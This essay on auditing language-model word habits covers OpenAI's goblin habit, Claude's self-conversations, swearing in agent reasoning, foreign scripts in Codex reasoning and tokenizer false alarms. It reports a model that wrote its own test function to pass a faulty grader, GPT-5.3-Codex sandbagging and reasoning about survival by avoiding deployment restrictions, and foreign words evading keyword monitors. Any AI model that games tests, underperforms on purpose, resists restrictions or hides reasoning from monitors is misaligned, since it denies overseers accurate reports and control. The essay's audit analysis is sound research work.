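OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one version of the model. Based on the earlier breakdown, total mentions should fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users start to see goblins as often as everyone else. Retiring a personality removes the prompt that brought out the habit most often, but it doesn't retrain the model, and users can still write a similar prompt themselves. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5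 for a wry sense of humour. After they told the model they liked its mention of goblins, goblins appeared in every other turn of the conversation.

OpenAI also changed the training itself by removing the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtering out training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward addresses the cause most directly. The filter should help to break the feedback loop, but it catches only listed words. It would miss an equally overfamiliar example that mentions no creatures, and a crude filter would also discard good answers about frogs.

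Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees first tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

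This instruction only hides the word. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free", which makes sense only if the model still has the habit. LM Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, used no such instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the site confirming the trend, with a chart of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words across GPT models.

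An instruction may not even hide a more serious habit completely. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted all of them. When explicitly instructed to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26%, whereas the original model had accepted none.

Suppression also makes the count an unreliable test of whether the repair worked. In Codex, a low goblin count might mean that the habit is gone or that the model is following its instruction. An auditor should repeat the count without the instruction and include new words that nobody has banned or filtered. A count from a model trained entirely after the reward was removed would be the most informative, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for such a model.

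Developers may also be able to prevent a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changes in how the model replied without a system prompt. In Llama 3.1, this reduced the share of replies with goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the share under the training prompt stayed above 60%. A developer could, in principle, keep a personality that often mentions goblins for the users who want it.

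### What the count contributed

People noticed the goblins before any program detected them. Users complained about the tone, a researcher suggested which words to check, and employees spotted the problem again in GPT-5.5. After GPT-5.5's release, people found the odd instruction in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that OpenAI published its account because so many people were talking about it.

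The count confirmed that the few uses of "goblin" the researcher had noticed were part of a real change. After that, the word was useful mainly for sorting text. OpenAI could divide replies by personality, responses by score and training examples by content, and check where "goblin" appeared in each case. An overfamiliar tone would have been much harder to trace, because someone would first have had to decide which replies were overfamiliar.

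Outsiders couldn't trace the word to its cause because they didn't have the reward scores and the training data. The day before they learned OpenAI's explanation, people were offering many theories. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several, including that the model had picked up programmers' slang, or that goblins gave it a safe way to think about cheating. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. His guess was close, but OpenAI identified a reward signal built for the Nerdy personality.

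The post's author also ran some quick experiments. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature starting with G. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it mentioned no goblins in ten replies, or in ten more with the Codex prompt. The author took these results as evidence that training was not the cause. A commenter below the post links to OpenAI's account and concludes that Alexander seems to have been right.

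These tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit. Users had seen goblins as unrequested metaphors in explanations, whereas the tests asked for the name of an animal. The samples were tiny. A model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its replies would still mention none in ten replies about 6% of the time. The Codex prompt also contained the instruction that suppressed goblins.

The habit OpenAI found was stylistic. Replacing "legal goblins" with "legal problems" would not change the advice. How the habit spread is more worrying, because a reward can also teach a model harmful behaviour in one setting that then appears in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)* describes experiments in which graders rewarded inaccurate answers in narrow subject areas, and the models became misaligned more broadly. The researchers chose that reward deliberately, whereas OpenAI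 did not know it was rewarding mentions of goblins.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar spread when they trained a small model on coding problems with a faulty grader. The model could get full marks by writing its own test function that approved any answer. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, it cheated in about 50% of its responses. It also cheated in 42% with no system prompt, and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A text search could have flagged the cheating because every such response had to define a function called "run_tests", but subtly bad advice doesn't require any particular word.

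## Word counts in models' self-talk and reasoning

Few word counts are ever explained the way OpenAI explained "goblin". Since 2025, researchers have published counts of spiritual language in conversations between two copies of Claude, of swearing in the reasoning of AI agents, and of foreign scripts in the reasoning of an OpenAI coding model. No one has publicly traced any of these habits to a cause in training. The value of these counts therefore depends on what they predict and on what people found when they read the transcripts.

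### Claude talking to itself

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a document about how it had tested the model. In one experiment, researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk for 30 turns, with a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". They collected 200 of these conversations and counted the words and emojis in them.

| Word or emoji | Average uses per transcript | Transcripts that contain it | Most uses in one transcript |
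|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "feel" | 37.0 | 100% | 96 |
| Dizzy-star emoji | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
| Folded-hands emoji | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |
| Spiral emoji | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

The average number of uses of "consciousness" per conversation is representative of the whole set. Every conversation contains the word, and leaving out the one with 553 uses lowers the average only from 95.7 to 93.4, which is still about three uses per turn.

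The average of 15.0 spiral emojis per transcript is misleading because one of the 200 transcripts contains 2,725 of the total of about 3,000. Without that transcript, the average would be about 1.4. Most of the transcripts contain no spirals.

The bootstrap, which redraws whole conversations at random, would show how much the average depends on the one extreme transcript. About 37% of the redrawn sets would leave it out, and their average would fall to between one and two. Other sets would include it twice, and their average would nearly double. An auditor who compared the average number of spirals in two versions of Claude would mostly be measuring whether one such conversation turned up in each sample.

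The extreme transcript is still worth reading because it shows what the model can do when a conversation goes far enough. It has about 90 spirals per turn, which is clearly unusual, and Anthropic added a note that the figure was not a typo. But one transcript can't show how often this happens. For that, an auditor needs the share of transcripts in which it occurs.

The table also has no baseline. Its top twelve words include "every", "always", "word" and "never", but it doesn't show whether Claude uses them more here than in other long conversations. Three uses of "consciousness" per turn is obviously a lot, but the situation partly explains it. In the sample transcripts, the conversation is openly between two AIs from the start, and one copy soon proposes discussing their experiences as AI models. A useful baseline would be conversations between two copies of a different model with the same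 prompt.

### What reading the conversations added

The counts don't show the order of events. The conversations usually began with a polite discussion of what it is like to be an AI, then moved to profuse mutual gratitude, and later to poetry, Sanskrit, emojis and empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tended to reach from many starting points.

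"Consciousness" is common in both the philosophical and spiritual parts of the conversations, so counting it can't separate them. The distinction matters when reporting how many conversations reach the blissful state. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share at about 100%. Anthropic reports that 90–100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness and related questions, but that "most", which could be well under 100%, had reached themes such as cosmic unity by turn 30.

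A word count also misses almost all of the last stage, because empty messages contain no words. Someone who saw only the totals for each turn might think the habit had faded just as it became most extreme.

Anthropic's researchers also let the models end the conversation at any point. The models usually ended it after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spirituality, emojis or silence. So the spiritual stage partly depends on the experiment keeping the conversation going after both models would have ended it.

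The blissful state also appeared in tests with a definite task. In automated alignment evaluations, some of which gave the model a harmful role, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a darknet operation with cryptocurrency laundering but ended up writing about a "gateless gate". This is a problem for auditors, since a conversation that has turned into poetry no longer tests what it was meant to test. Counting spiritual words could find such transcripts with little effort.

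### Rival explanations of the drift

Anthropic says it did not intentionally train for this behaviour. Scott Alexander has suggested that Claude has a slight hippie bias, which builds up when two copies keep responding to each other. Even a small bias would be enough, because if each message were 10% more spiritual than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 steps. This explains the gradual drift well and fits the short conversations, which ended before much could build up.

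It explains the silence less well. In *Claude Finds God*, Clara Collier objected to two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, that a loop that reinforces itself should lead to more text, not less. Neither had an answer. Perhaps the two copies become so alike that each message is easy to predict from the last, until there is nothing left to add. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could test this by measuring whether its uncertainty about the next token falls steadily over the conversation.

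Other explanations concern where the bias comes from. The philosopher Robert Long points to the warm, curious and philosophical personality that Anthropic gave Claude in training. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks that the assistant character has a void where a personality should be, and that spiritual language is an attempt to describe it. Both ideas are compatible with Alexander's feedback loop, since either could explain the initial bias that the loop amplifies.

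The conversations may also reflect some kind of experience. Anthropic discusses the results in a chapter on the model's welfare, but says the connection between such expressions and any experience is unclear. When researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it said they looked like joyful experiences, if it had experiences at all. But Eleos AI Research, which interviewed the model for Anthropic, found that its claims about consciousness changed dramatically with small changes in the prompt. Claude's interpretation of the transcripts is therefore weak evidence, and the word counts would be the same whether or not the conversations reflected experience.

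Users had seen similar behaviour in earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, apparently no longer does this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz speculates that it recognises the danger of such states and steers away from them. If Opus 4.5 no longer behaves this way, explanations based on something common to all language models look weaker, and a change in personality training seems a more plausible explanation. Repeating the 200 conversations with each new model, using the same prompts and number of turns, would show when the change happened and how complete it was.

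### Swearing in agents' reasoning

*Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from the benchmarking company Vals AI, looks at a small model made by the company Thinking Machines. The researcher, Connor Frank, searched transcripts of 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks, where a run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The transcripts came with the results of the runs. The model had written "fuck" 316 times across 50 of them.

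As with the spirals, a few transcripts dominate the total. Two runs that got stuck in loops contain 241 of the 316 swear words. One of them includes a single reply of more than 500,000 characters, about the length of a novel, that repeats the same few sentences. The other 48 runs contain 75 swear words, or about 1.6 each. The number of runs with swearing is therefore a much better measure of the habit than the number of swear words.

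Frank's program read only the model's own reasoning and messages, not commands or their results. It left out the programming language Brainfuck, a gene called FucK and a text encoding called WTF-8. But it also left out censored spellings, and in one run the model wrote "F*CK" 787 times and the full word only five times. The table therefore counts that run as a minor case, although a reader would probably call it one of the worst.

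Frank then extended the search to 200,353 runs by 102 models on 21 benchmarks. According to Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), 88 of the models never swore. Charter 97's *ИИ начал ругаться матом при решении сложных задач* (2026) reports swearing in 635 runs, about 0.3% of the total.

Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro used swear words most often, in 267 of its 3,247 runs (8.2%), usually "wtf". Half of the runs with swearing came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, given a working copy and a description of its behaviour. Swear words appeared in 133 of the model's 198 ProgramBench runs, and in about 4.4% of its other runs.

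The earlier MiMo V2.5 Pro, a good baseline, swore in none of its 198 runs on the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, while the newer version swore in 19 of its 198. If the two versions were equally likely to swear, all 19 runs with swearing would come from the same version only about once in 260,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the runs include repeated attempts at the same task, but the difference is clearly real.

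All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. None of the 44 older models in Vals AI's study swore. Vals AI had too little reasoning text from 23 of them to conclude much, but the other 21 produced no swear words in 38,080 runs. Outside the study, however, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) mentions a bug report from December 2025 in which Claude swore at a broken coding challenge and gave up.

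Frank doesn't claim to know the cause. His guess, which Wilton (2026) also reports in *Sweary AI*, is that developers now train models on longer and harder tasks, where they reach more dead ends. Swearing at a dead end is common in the human text that models learn from. Training that rewards only the result may also put little pressure on the wording of the reasoning. Long reasoning may not be the only cause, however. Fireworks made Ember-1 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and trained it to need about 40% fewer reasoning tokens, yet Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for K3.

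### Does swearing predict failure?

TechSpot reports that runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. The 12% appears to come from a small group of runs. Five models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 36 runs. Vals AI had results for 33 of these, and 29 of the 33 (88%) failed. MiMo V2.6 Pro accounts for 27 of the 36 runs, so the figure mostly reflects one model. It also doesn't cover the much more common "wtf".

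With only 33 runs, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. Even the top of that range is well below 39%. The results for Inkling 2 Small are similar, since 46 of its 48 graded runs with swearing failed.

Vals AI's first report concludes that swearing "doesn't predict failure", even though 46 of the 48 runs in which the model swore failed. It gives two reasons. The first is that about 75% of all the model's graded runs failed, but at that rate one would expect only 36 failures among the 48. The second is that 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing, so searching for swearing would find only about 4% of the failures. A run in which this model swore had still very probably failed.

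Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that 8% of 1,000 runs contain swearing, 88% of the runs with swearing fail, and 61% of all runs fail.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| No swearing | 540 | 380 | 920 |
| All runs | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

Searching for swearing has a precision of about 88%, compared with the 61% an auditor would get by picking runs at random. But it finds only 70 of the 610 failures, a recall of about 12%. A run without swearing still has a 59% chance of failing, so the absence of swearing is almost no evidence that a run succeeded.

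The 12% recall is too high for most models. It combines the 8% of MiMo V2.6 Pro's runs that contained any swear word with the 88% failure rate for runs containing "fuck", which is pooled from several models. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "fuck" in only 0.8% of its runs. At that rate, a search of 1,000 runs would flag eight and find about seven of the 610 failures, or roughly 1%. At 0.3%, the rate for any swearing across all 102 models, it would find about three, even if milder words predicted failure as well as "fuck" does.

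Task difficulty may explain much of the link between swearing and failure. For example, if 90% of runs fail on the harder half of the tasks and 32% fail on the easier half, 61% fail overall. A model that swears at random, but only on the hard tasks, would then fail in 90% of the runs where it swears. An auditor could use the swearing to identify hard tasks, which the benchmark's results would already show, but not to tell which attempts at a hard task failed.

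Models may swear more on difficult tasks and in long runs. Half of the swearing runs by MiMo V2.6 Pro came from one demanding benchmark. With Inkling 2 Small, no run shorter than 100 steps contained "fuck", compared with 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more. Long runs give a model more chances to swear, but they may also be long because the task is going badly. Vals AI notes that the benchmarks with the longest runs also have the most swearing, so it can't separate the effects of benchmark and run length. A better test would compare runs with and without swearing by the same model on the same task. Vals AI ran at least some tasks more than once, so this should be feasible.

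Timing also affects whether the count could be useful while an agent is running. Vals AI found "fuck" in 112 of Inkling 2 Small's steps, and 95 of those were past the midpoint of a run, when much of the computing time had already been used. MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote it earlier, with 24 of 35 such steps in the first half. If the word still predicts failure after accounting for task difficulty, a warning that early could save money by prompting someone to stop the run or change the instructions.

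Swear words may be most useful to an auditor for finding the right place in a long transcript. Inkling 2 Small swore in one run when it discovered that its own cleanup command had been killing its jobs, and in another when it believed it had made a breakthrough. In a third run, it was supposed to locate damage in a metal plate, wrote that nothing was working, and submitted an answer twelve steps later. This run deserves a closer look, mainly to check whether the agent told the user that the answer was unreliable. The swearing doesn't show whether it did, but it helps the reader find the moment when the agent gave up.

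### Foreign scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Cyrillic. That was about 34 times the share for GPT-5 (0.016%) and 46 times the share for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha (0.012%).

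This is a far larger rise than the one for "goblin", though from a very low starting point. The share is about one token in 180, compared with one in 6,250 for GPT-5. Some foreign characters take several tokens, which could inflate the share somewhat, but that alone seems unlikely to produce a 34-fold difference between models from the same company. Greek letters in formulas could also add to the total if the program counted them. Neither problem probably explains the whole result, because Apollo says the words often had the right meaning for the English sentence around them, as if someone thinking in English had used the Russian word for "check" and carried on.

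Apollo also found that the foreign words were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The 0.55% share is therefore ambiguous, like the average number of spiral emojis. It could come from an occasional foreign word in most transcripts, which would be a general habit of mixing languages. It could also come almost entirely from broken loops, if these made up 1% of the text and about half of their tokens were foreign. In that case, the foreign words would be a symptom of the model getting stuck, much like the swearing. Measuring the share of transcripts that contain a foreign word, separately for looping and normal reasoning, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

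Apollo's other results don't support the idea that the model was hiding something in another language. Its rate of covert deception was low and comparable to GPT-5's, despite the 34-fold difference in foreign tokens. The model did sometimes underperform deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. But this reasoning was explicit enough for Apollo to identify and document it. The foreign words could have hidden other cases that Apollo missed, although the published results contain no evidence of that.

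The habit makes keyword monitoring less reliable, because a program that searches the chain of thought for English words such as "sabotage" will miss their Chinese equivalents. Translating the reasoning before searching it would be an easy precaution, and it should work well if most of the Chinese words are straightforward substitutions for English ones.

### Testing whether odd words mean anything

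Unusual English words are harder to interpret than foreign ones, because a dictionary may not help. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, often used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its chain of thought, sometimes where their ordinary meanings made little sense. These words could be clutter left over from training, or they could have acquired a meaning for the model that people don't know. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning.

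In one informal test, o3 ignored some of its own odd words when they were put in a prompt. This is mild evidence against the words working as a general code. If "overshadow" reliably triggered some behaviour wherever it appeared, it should have had some effect in a prompt.

But the test can't show that the words have no effect in the model's own reasoning. Models learn to treat a user's message differently from their own chain of thought, so a word could have an effect in one and not the other. It might also work only in combination with other words, or only at a certain point in a difficult problem. And a model may well ignore a stray word in a prompt as a mistake, even if the same word affects its reasoning.

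A reaction would have been hard to interpret too, because a model that became more cautious after reading "disclaim" might be responding to the word's ordinary English meaning. To rule this out, the tester would also have to insert close synonyms and check that they had a smaller effect. Asking the model what the word means is easier, but its answer could be a plausible guess.

A better test would edit the reasoning itself. The investigator copies a chain of thought that contains the odd word, replaces that word with a neutral one in the copy, and has the model continue from each version many times. If the final answers are equally good and equally varied, the word probably had little effect at that point. A third version with a different neutral word would show how much any small edit changes the answers.

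Testing a word's effect by replacing it in the model's reasoning takes a lot of work. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time with the original word, an investigator needs nearly 400 continuations from each version of the reasoning to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 50%. The investigator must also be able to edit the reasoning and restart the model from the middle of it, which companies usually don't let outsiders do.

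Even a clear effect would not prove that the word has a meaning. The word might help because it gives the model another step of computation before it answers, or because it breaks up a repetitive loop. To prove that it has a meaning, an investigator would need to show that it changes the reasoning in the same specific way across many problems, for example by making the model drop its current approach. The investigator could then predict what the model would do after writing the word in a new problem.

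### How informative each count was

Swearing is the only one of these habits with a measured link to an outcome. It predicted failure with high precision in a small number of runs, but nearly all failures occurred without it, and it may mainly indicate that a task was hard. Swearing can help readers choose which transcripts to read first, but it is much too weak a signal for estimating how often an agent fails.

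The word counts from Claude's conversations describe a pattern that people had already seen in earlier models. They usefully measured how widespread the philosophical talk was in this experiment, but the most important findings came from reading the transcripts, which showed the order of the stages, the silence at the end, and that the same behaviour appeared during audits. Explanations for the pattern remain speculative.

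The foreign scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex are the least understood. The rise is large, and its link with loops is a promising lead, but the cause has not been established. There is no sign so far that the scripts come with more deception. They could still make the model's reasoning harder to monitor, so they deserve the most follow-up work, starting with a count of how many transcripts contain them.

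## False alarms from house style and tokenizers

Spirals, swear words and foreign scripts each stood out enough for someone to investigate. A vocabulary scan of a current chatbot can turn up thousands of over-used words and phrases, most of which seem to be just the model's usual style.

Druck (2026) published such a count, *AI Tells*, for the marketing company Graphite. Graphite took 10,000 human articles and had nine models each write 10,000 articles on the same topics. It found nearly 13,000 words, phrases and patterns that models use more often than people do. For example, Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers did.

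Large changes between versions are also routine. GPT-6 Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas OpenAI's "goblin" count rose by a factor of only 2.75. Nothing about "need not" suggests a hidden behaviour. Graphite found around 3,700 over-used items in Astra's writing alone. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 600 hours. If five mattered, the list's precision would be about 0.1%.

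### Habits of grammar and rhetoric

Models also overuse certain constructions. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) measured features that slow human readers down, such as long stacks of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator") and verbs made on the spot from nouns ("calendar it"). They compared 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models with film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and 2,934 student essays.

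All nine of the stronger models used more rare word combinations than people did. They also more often used verbs that normally need a living subject to describe lifeless things. This second habit could easily mislead an auditor, because a scan of coding transcripts might flag "bites" and "swallows" as aggressive language. In one of the researchers' examples, "swallows" describes code that ignores an error.

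To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Translation should preserve the meaning, so a feature that disappears was probably a choice of style. Most of the difficult features became rarer in the stronger models' text. Machine translation tends to replace rare wording with common wording in any text. That must explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because the text of two older Llama models changed much less.

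The researchers suspect that training for correct answers in limited space favours compressed language. When they fine-tuned a model with a length penalty, it learned to pick the shorter of two ways to say the same thing, even for constructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it produced the habits of commercial models.

Habits can also differ by genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared text from three sizes of Claude model with human writing in seven genres and found that use of the "not X, but Y" family of corrections differed by genre.

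| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Model rate per 10,000 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

An auditor who pooled these genres could find over-use or under-use depending on the mix. But the evidence is weak. Only the results for oratory (p = 0.03) and for questions and answers (p = 0.05) reach the usual threshold for significance, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would do so after a correction for seven tests. The human speeches are also much older than the models' text.

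Boggia checked an Italian version of the counting program by hand and found that 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most hits were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version makes errors at the same rates, the human question-and-answer writing contains about 1.4 real corrections per 10,000 words and the models' about 1.1. Most of the models' apparent under-use would then disappear, while the model-to-human ratio for oratory would rise to about 11. A search pattern's precision needs to be checked on both model and human text, because different error rates can create or hide a gap between them.

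### Does human feedback cause over-use?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested a popular explanation for word overuse: the people who rate responses during training slightly prefer certain words. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had further training that included human preferences. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the other's.

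Some of the other large increases are false alarms. "Radar" rose by 2,590%, but Juzek and Ward found that several of the abstracts were about radar, and only the trained model repeated the word in its continuations. "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is probably on the list for a similar reason. Most of the top 20 words occur 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output, or roughly once in a sample of about two million words, so the large percentages partly reflect a tiny starting count.

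The researchers then had people choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of the suspect words they contained. In the 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs left after exclusions, raters preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, which was significant in a chi-squared test.

That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs and gives a z of 33, but it compares the 52.4% with zero when it should compare it with 50%, an even split. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so z against 50% is only about 1.5. Raters also preferred the wordier version less often when it contained "nuanced" (46.6% of choices) than when it didn't (54.5%).

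Human feedback is still a plausible cause, since training can amplify a preference too slight for a small experiment to establish. But the two Llama versions also differ in other training, such as training on example responses. Clark and colleagues found that difficult features were more common in the instruction-trained version of another model, Olmo, than in its base version, and more common still in its reasoning version. This suggests that later training contributes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

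Some habits may begin earlier in training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that em dashes are a remnant of markdown, the plain-text symbols that many web pages and code repositories use for headings and lists. When told to avoid markdown, twelve models dropped nearly all their headings and bullet points, but most kept using em dashes. Rates ranged from zero in Llama models to 9.1 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1. Base models, which have not been trained on human feedback, also showed the tendency.

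Another theory is that models use dashes to save tokens. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, doubts it, because a comma would often be just as short. Several ordinary mechanisms can produce a large outlier, and an auditor can't tell from its size which one did.

### Why lists of marker words expire

GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, according to Druck. A program that treats the em dash as a sign of AI writing would therefore rate Astra's writing as more human than theirs. Across the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, the average strength of 11 well-known markers, such as "delve", has fallen by 21% to 50%.

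New habits have replaced them. Astra uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" 12 times as often as people do, and its overall word choice is slightly further from human writing than Sol's. Claude Opus 5.5, however, scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of difficult features. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions "quietly" as a word that AI models currently overuse.

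Graphite's figures give a rough idea of how quickly a list of markers goes out of date. Sol and Astra have about the same number of markers, and 45% of the markers found in either model occur in both. About 62% of Sol's list therefore still works for Astra. If each new version kept the same share of the remaining markers, only about a quarter of the list would still work after three versions.

A fixed word list can miss habits and raise false alarms. A new model may score zero on last year's words and still have a strong habit that the list doesn't cover. Since hundreds of words change with every release, a new outlier is not alarming in itself. An auditor should repeat the vocabulary scan for each version and keep the old list mainly to check whether known habits have faded.

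### Human baselines drift too

Em dashes became more common in text published under human names while some models were cutting back on them. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* covers 490,000 English web pages, where em dashes rose from 4.2 per 10,000 words in mid-2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. A model that consistently wrote 20 per 10,000 words would appear to overuse them by a factor of 4.8 against the older pages and 1.8 against the newer ones.

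More formal writing shows similar rises. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that unspaced em dashes in press releases from the US Congress more than doubled in 2025, after four stable years. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a large increase in em dashes in the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints, and Brewster (2026) found a 5.7-fold rise in top essays on the newsletter platform Substack.

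Much of this may be text that chatbots wrote or edited. Spontaneous speech is a better test of whether people's own word use has changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation and uses a classifier to remove scripted episodes.

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers combined other words whose frequency had previously followed a similar path. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, but it ended 15% below. In a general sample of podcasts, it was only 9% above the estimate early on and 35% below it later. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated in the science and technology podcasts.

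The decline began around when OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public started to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI text. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word, or may have heard it less from newer models. GPT-5 has a much weaker tendency to use it.

An experiment with 496 people shows that chatbots can influence speech directly. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot instructed to use particular synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the alternative.

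Shifts of this size hardly affect a word that a model uses 100 times too often, but they can easily create or erase a difference of 30%. An auditor who needs a human baseline should record its date and keep a fixed sample from before November 2022, although that sample will lack newer topics.

### One word, several tokens

The false alarms so far involve real changes in text, but tokenizers can create an apparent change where the text is identical. Many tokenizers treat a space as part of the word after it, so "lantern" in the middle of a sentence and "lantern" straight after a quotation mark can be different tokens. A capital letter can produce another token or split the word into pieces. Words in languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training text usually split into more pieces, so a change in the mix of languages also changes token totals.

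In this invented example, two versions of a model each write a million words, and both use "lantern" exactly 1,000 times. The counting program removes spaces from each token, converts it to lowercase, and then looks for "lantern".

| | Uses in each text | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lantern" after a space | 600 | One token | One token |
| "Lantern" at the start of a line | 250 | "L" + "antern" | One token |
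| "lantern" after a quotation mark | 150 | "l" + "antern" | One token |
| Matches the program finds | | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens in the text | | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Matches per million tokens | | 500 | 667 |
| Uses per million words | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The program reports a 33% rise. With counts this large, z is about 5.6, enough to pass the strict threshold for a scan of 50,000 words. The program's output also shows that the fragment "antern" has dropped from 400 uses to none, which might look like a second discovery.

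Counting normalised words avoids both errors. The program joins the tokens back into text, converts it to lower case, splits it at spaces and punctuation, and divides each word's count by the total number of words. Juzek and Ward also grouped forms such as "delve" and "delves". Normalising discards information, so an auditor interested in unusual capitals or punctuation should also count the original characters.

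A change in the total number of tokens can distort a word's rate per million tokens, even when the word itself remains one token. Tunguz quotes the developer Simon Willison, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 used 1.46 times as many tokens as before for the same text, which is above Anthropic's own range. At that ratio, the rate of a word used just as often would appear to fall by about 32%.

### Symbols in pieces

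Emojis that take several tokens, like the rocket, cause a similar problem. Computers store most emojis as four bytes, and the rocket and the party popper begin with the same two. When a scan flags a token for those two bytes, the cause could be either emoji or any of hundreds of other symbols.

A program that converts tokens to text one at a time adds to the false alarms because it can't display part of an emoji. It prints a replacement mark for each piece, and this mark becomes an outlier even though the model wrote a valid emoji. Sometimes the model does cause the error. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that tokenizers built from bytes unavoidably allow models to produce sequences that don't form valid characters. Joining all the tokens before converting them separates the two causes, because only the model's own errors remain.

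Punctuation has variants too. In a small test in Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 62 em dashes, all with spaces around them, and GPT-4.1 wrote 58, of which 52 had no spaces. A search for unspaced dashes alone would find none from Claude and make it look as if only GPT-4.1 had the habit. A search can also match too many dashes. Every dateline in the congressional press releases contains a spaced em dash, so a program that counted those would have found dashes in every release and missed much of the change in the prose.

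### Tokens that a model barely learned

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A string can therefore get its own token and then hardly ever appear in training. The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a leading space, which made some older models produce bizarre replies.

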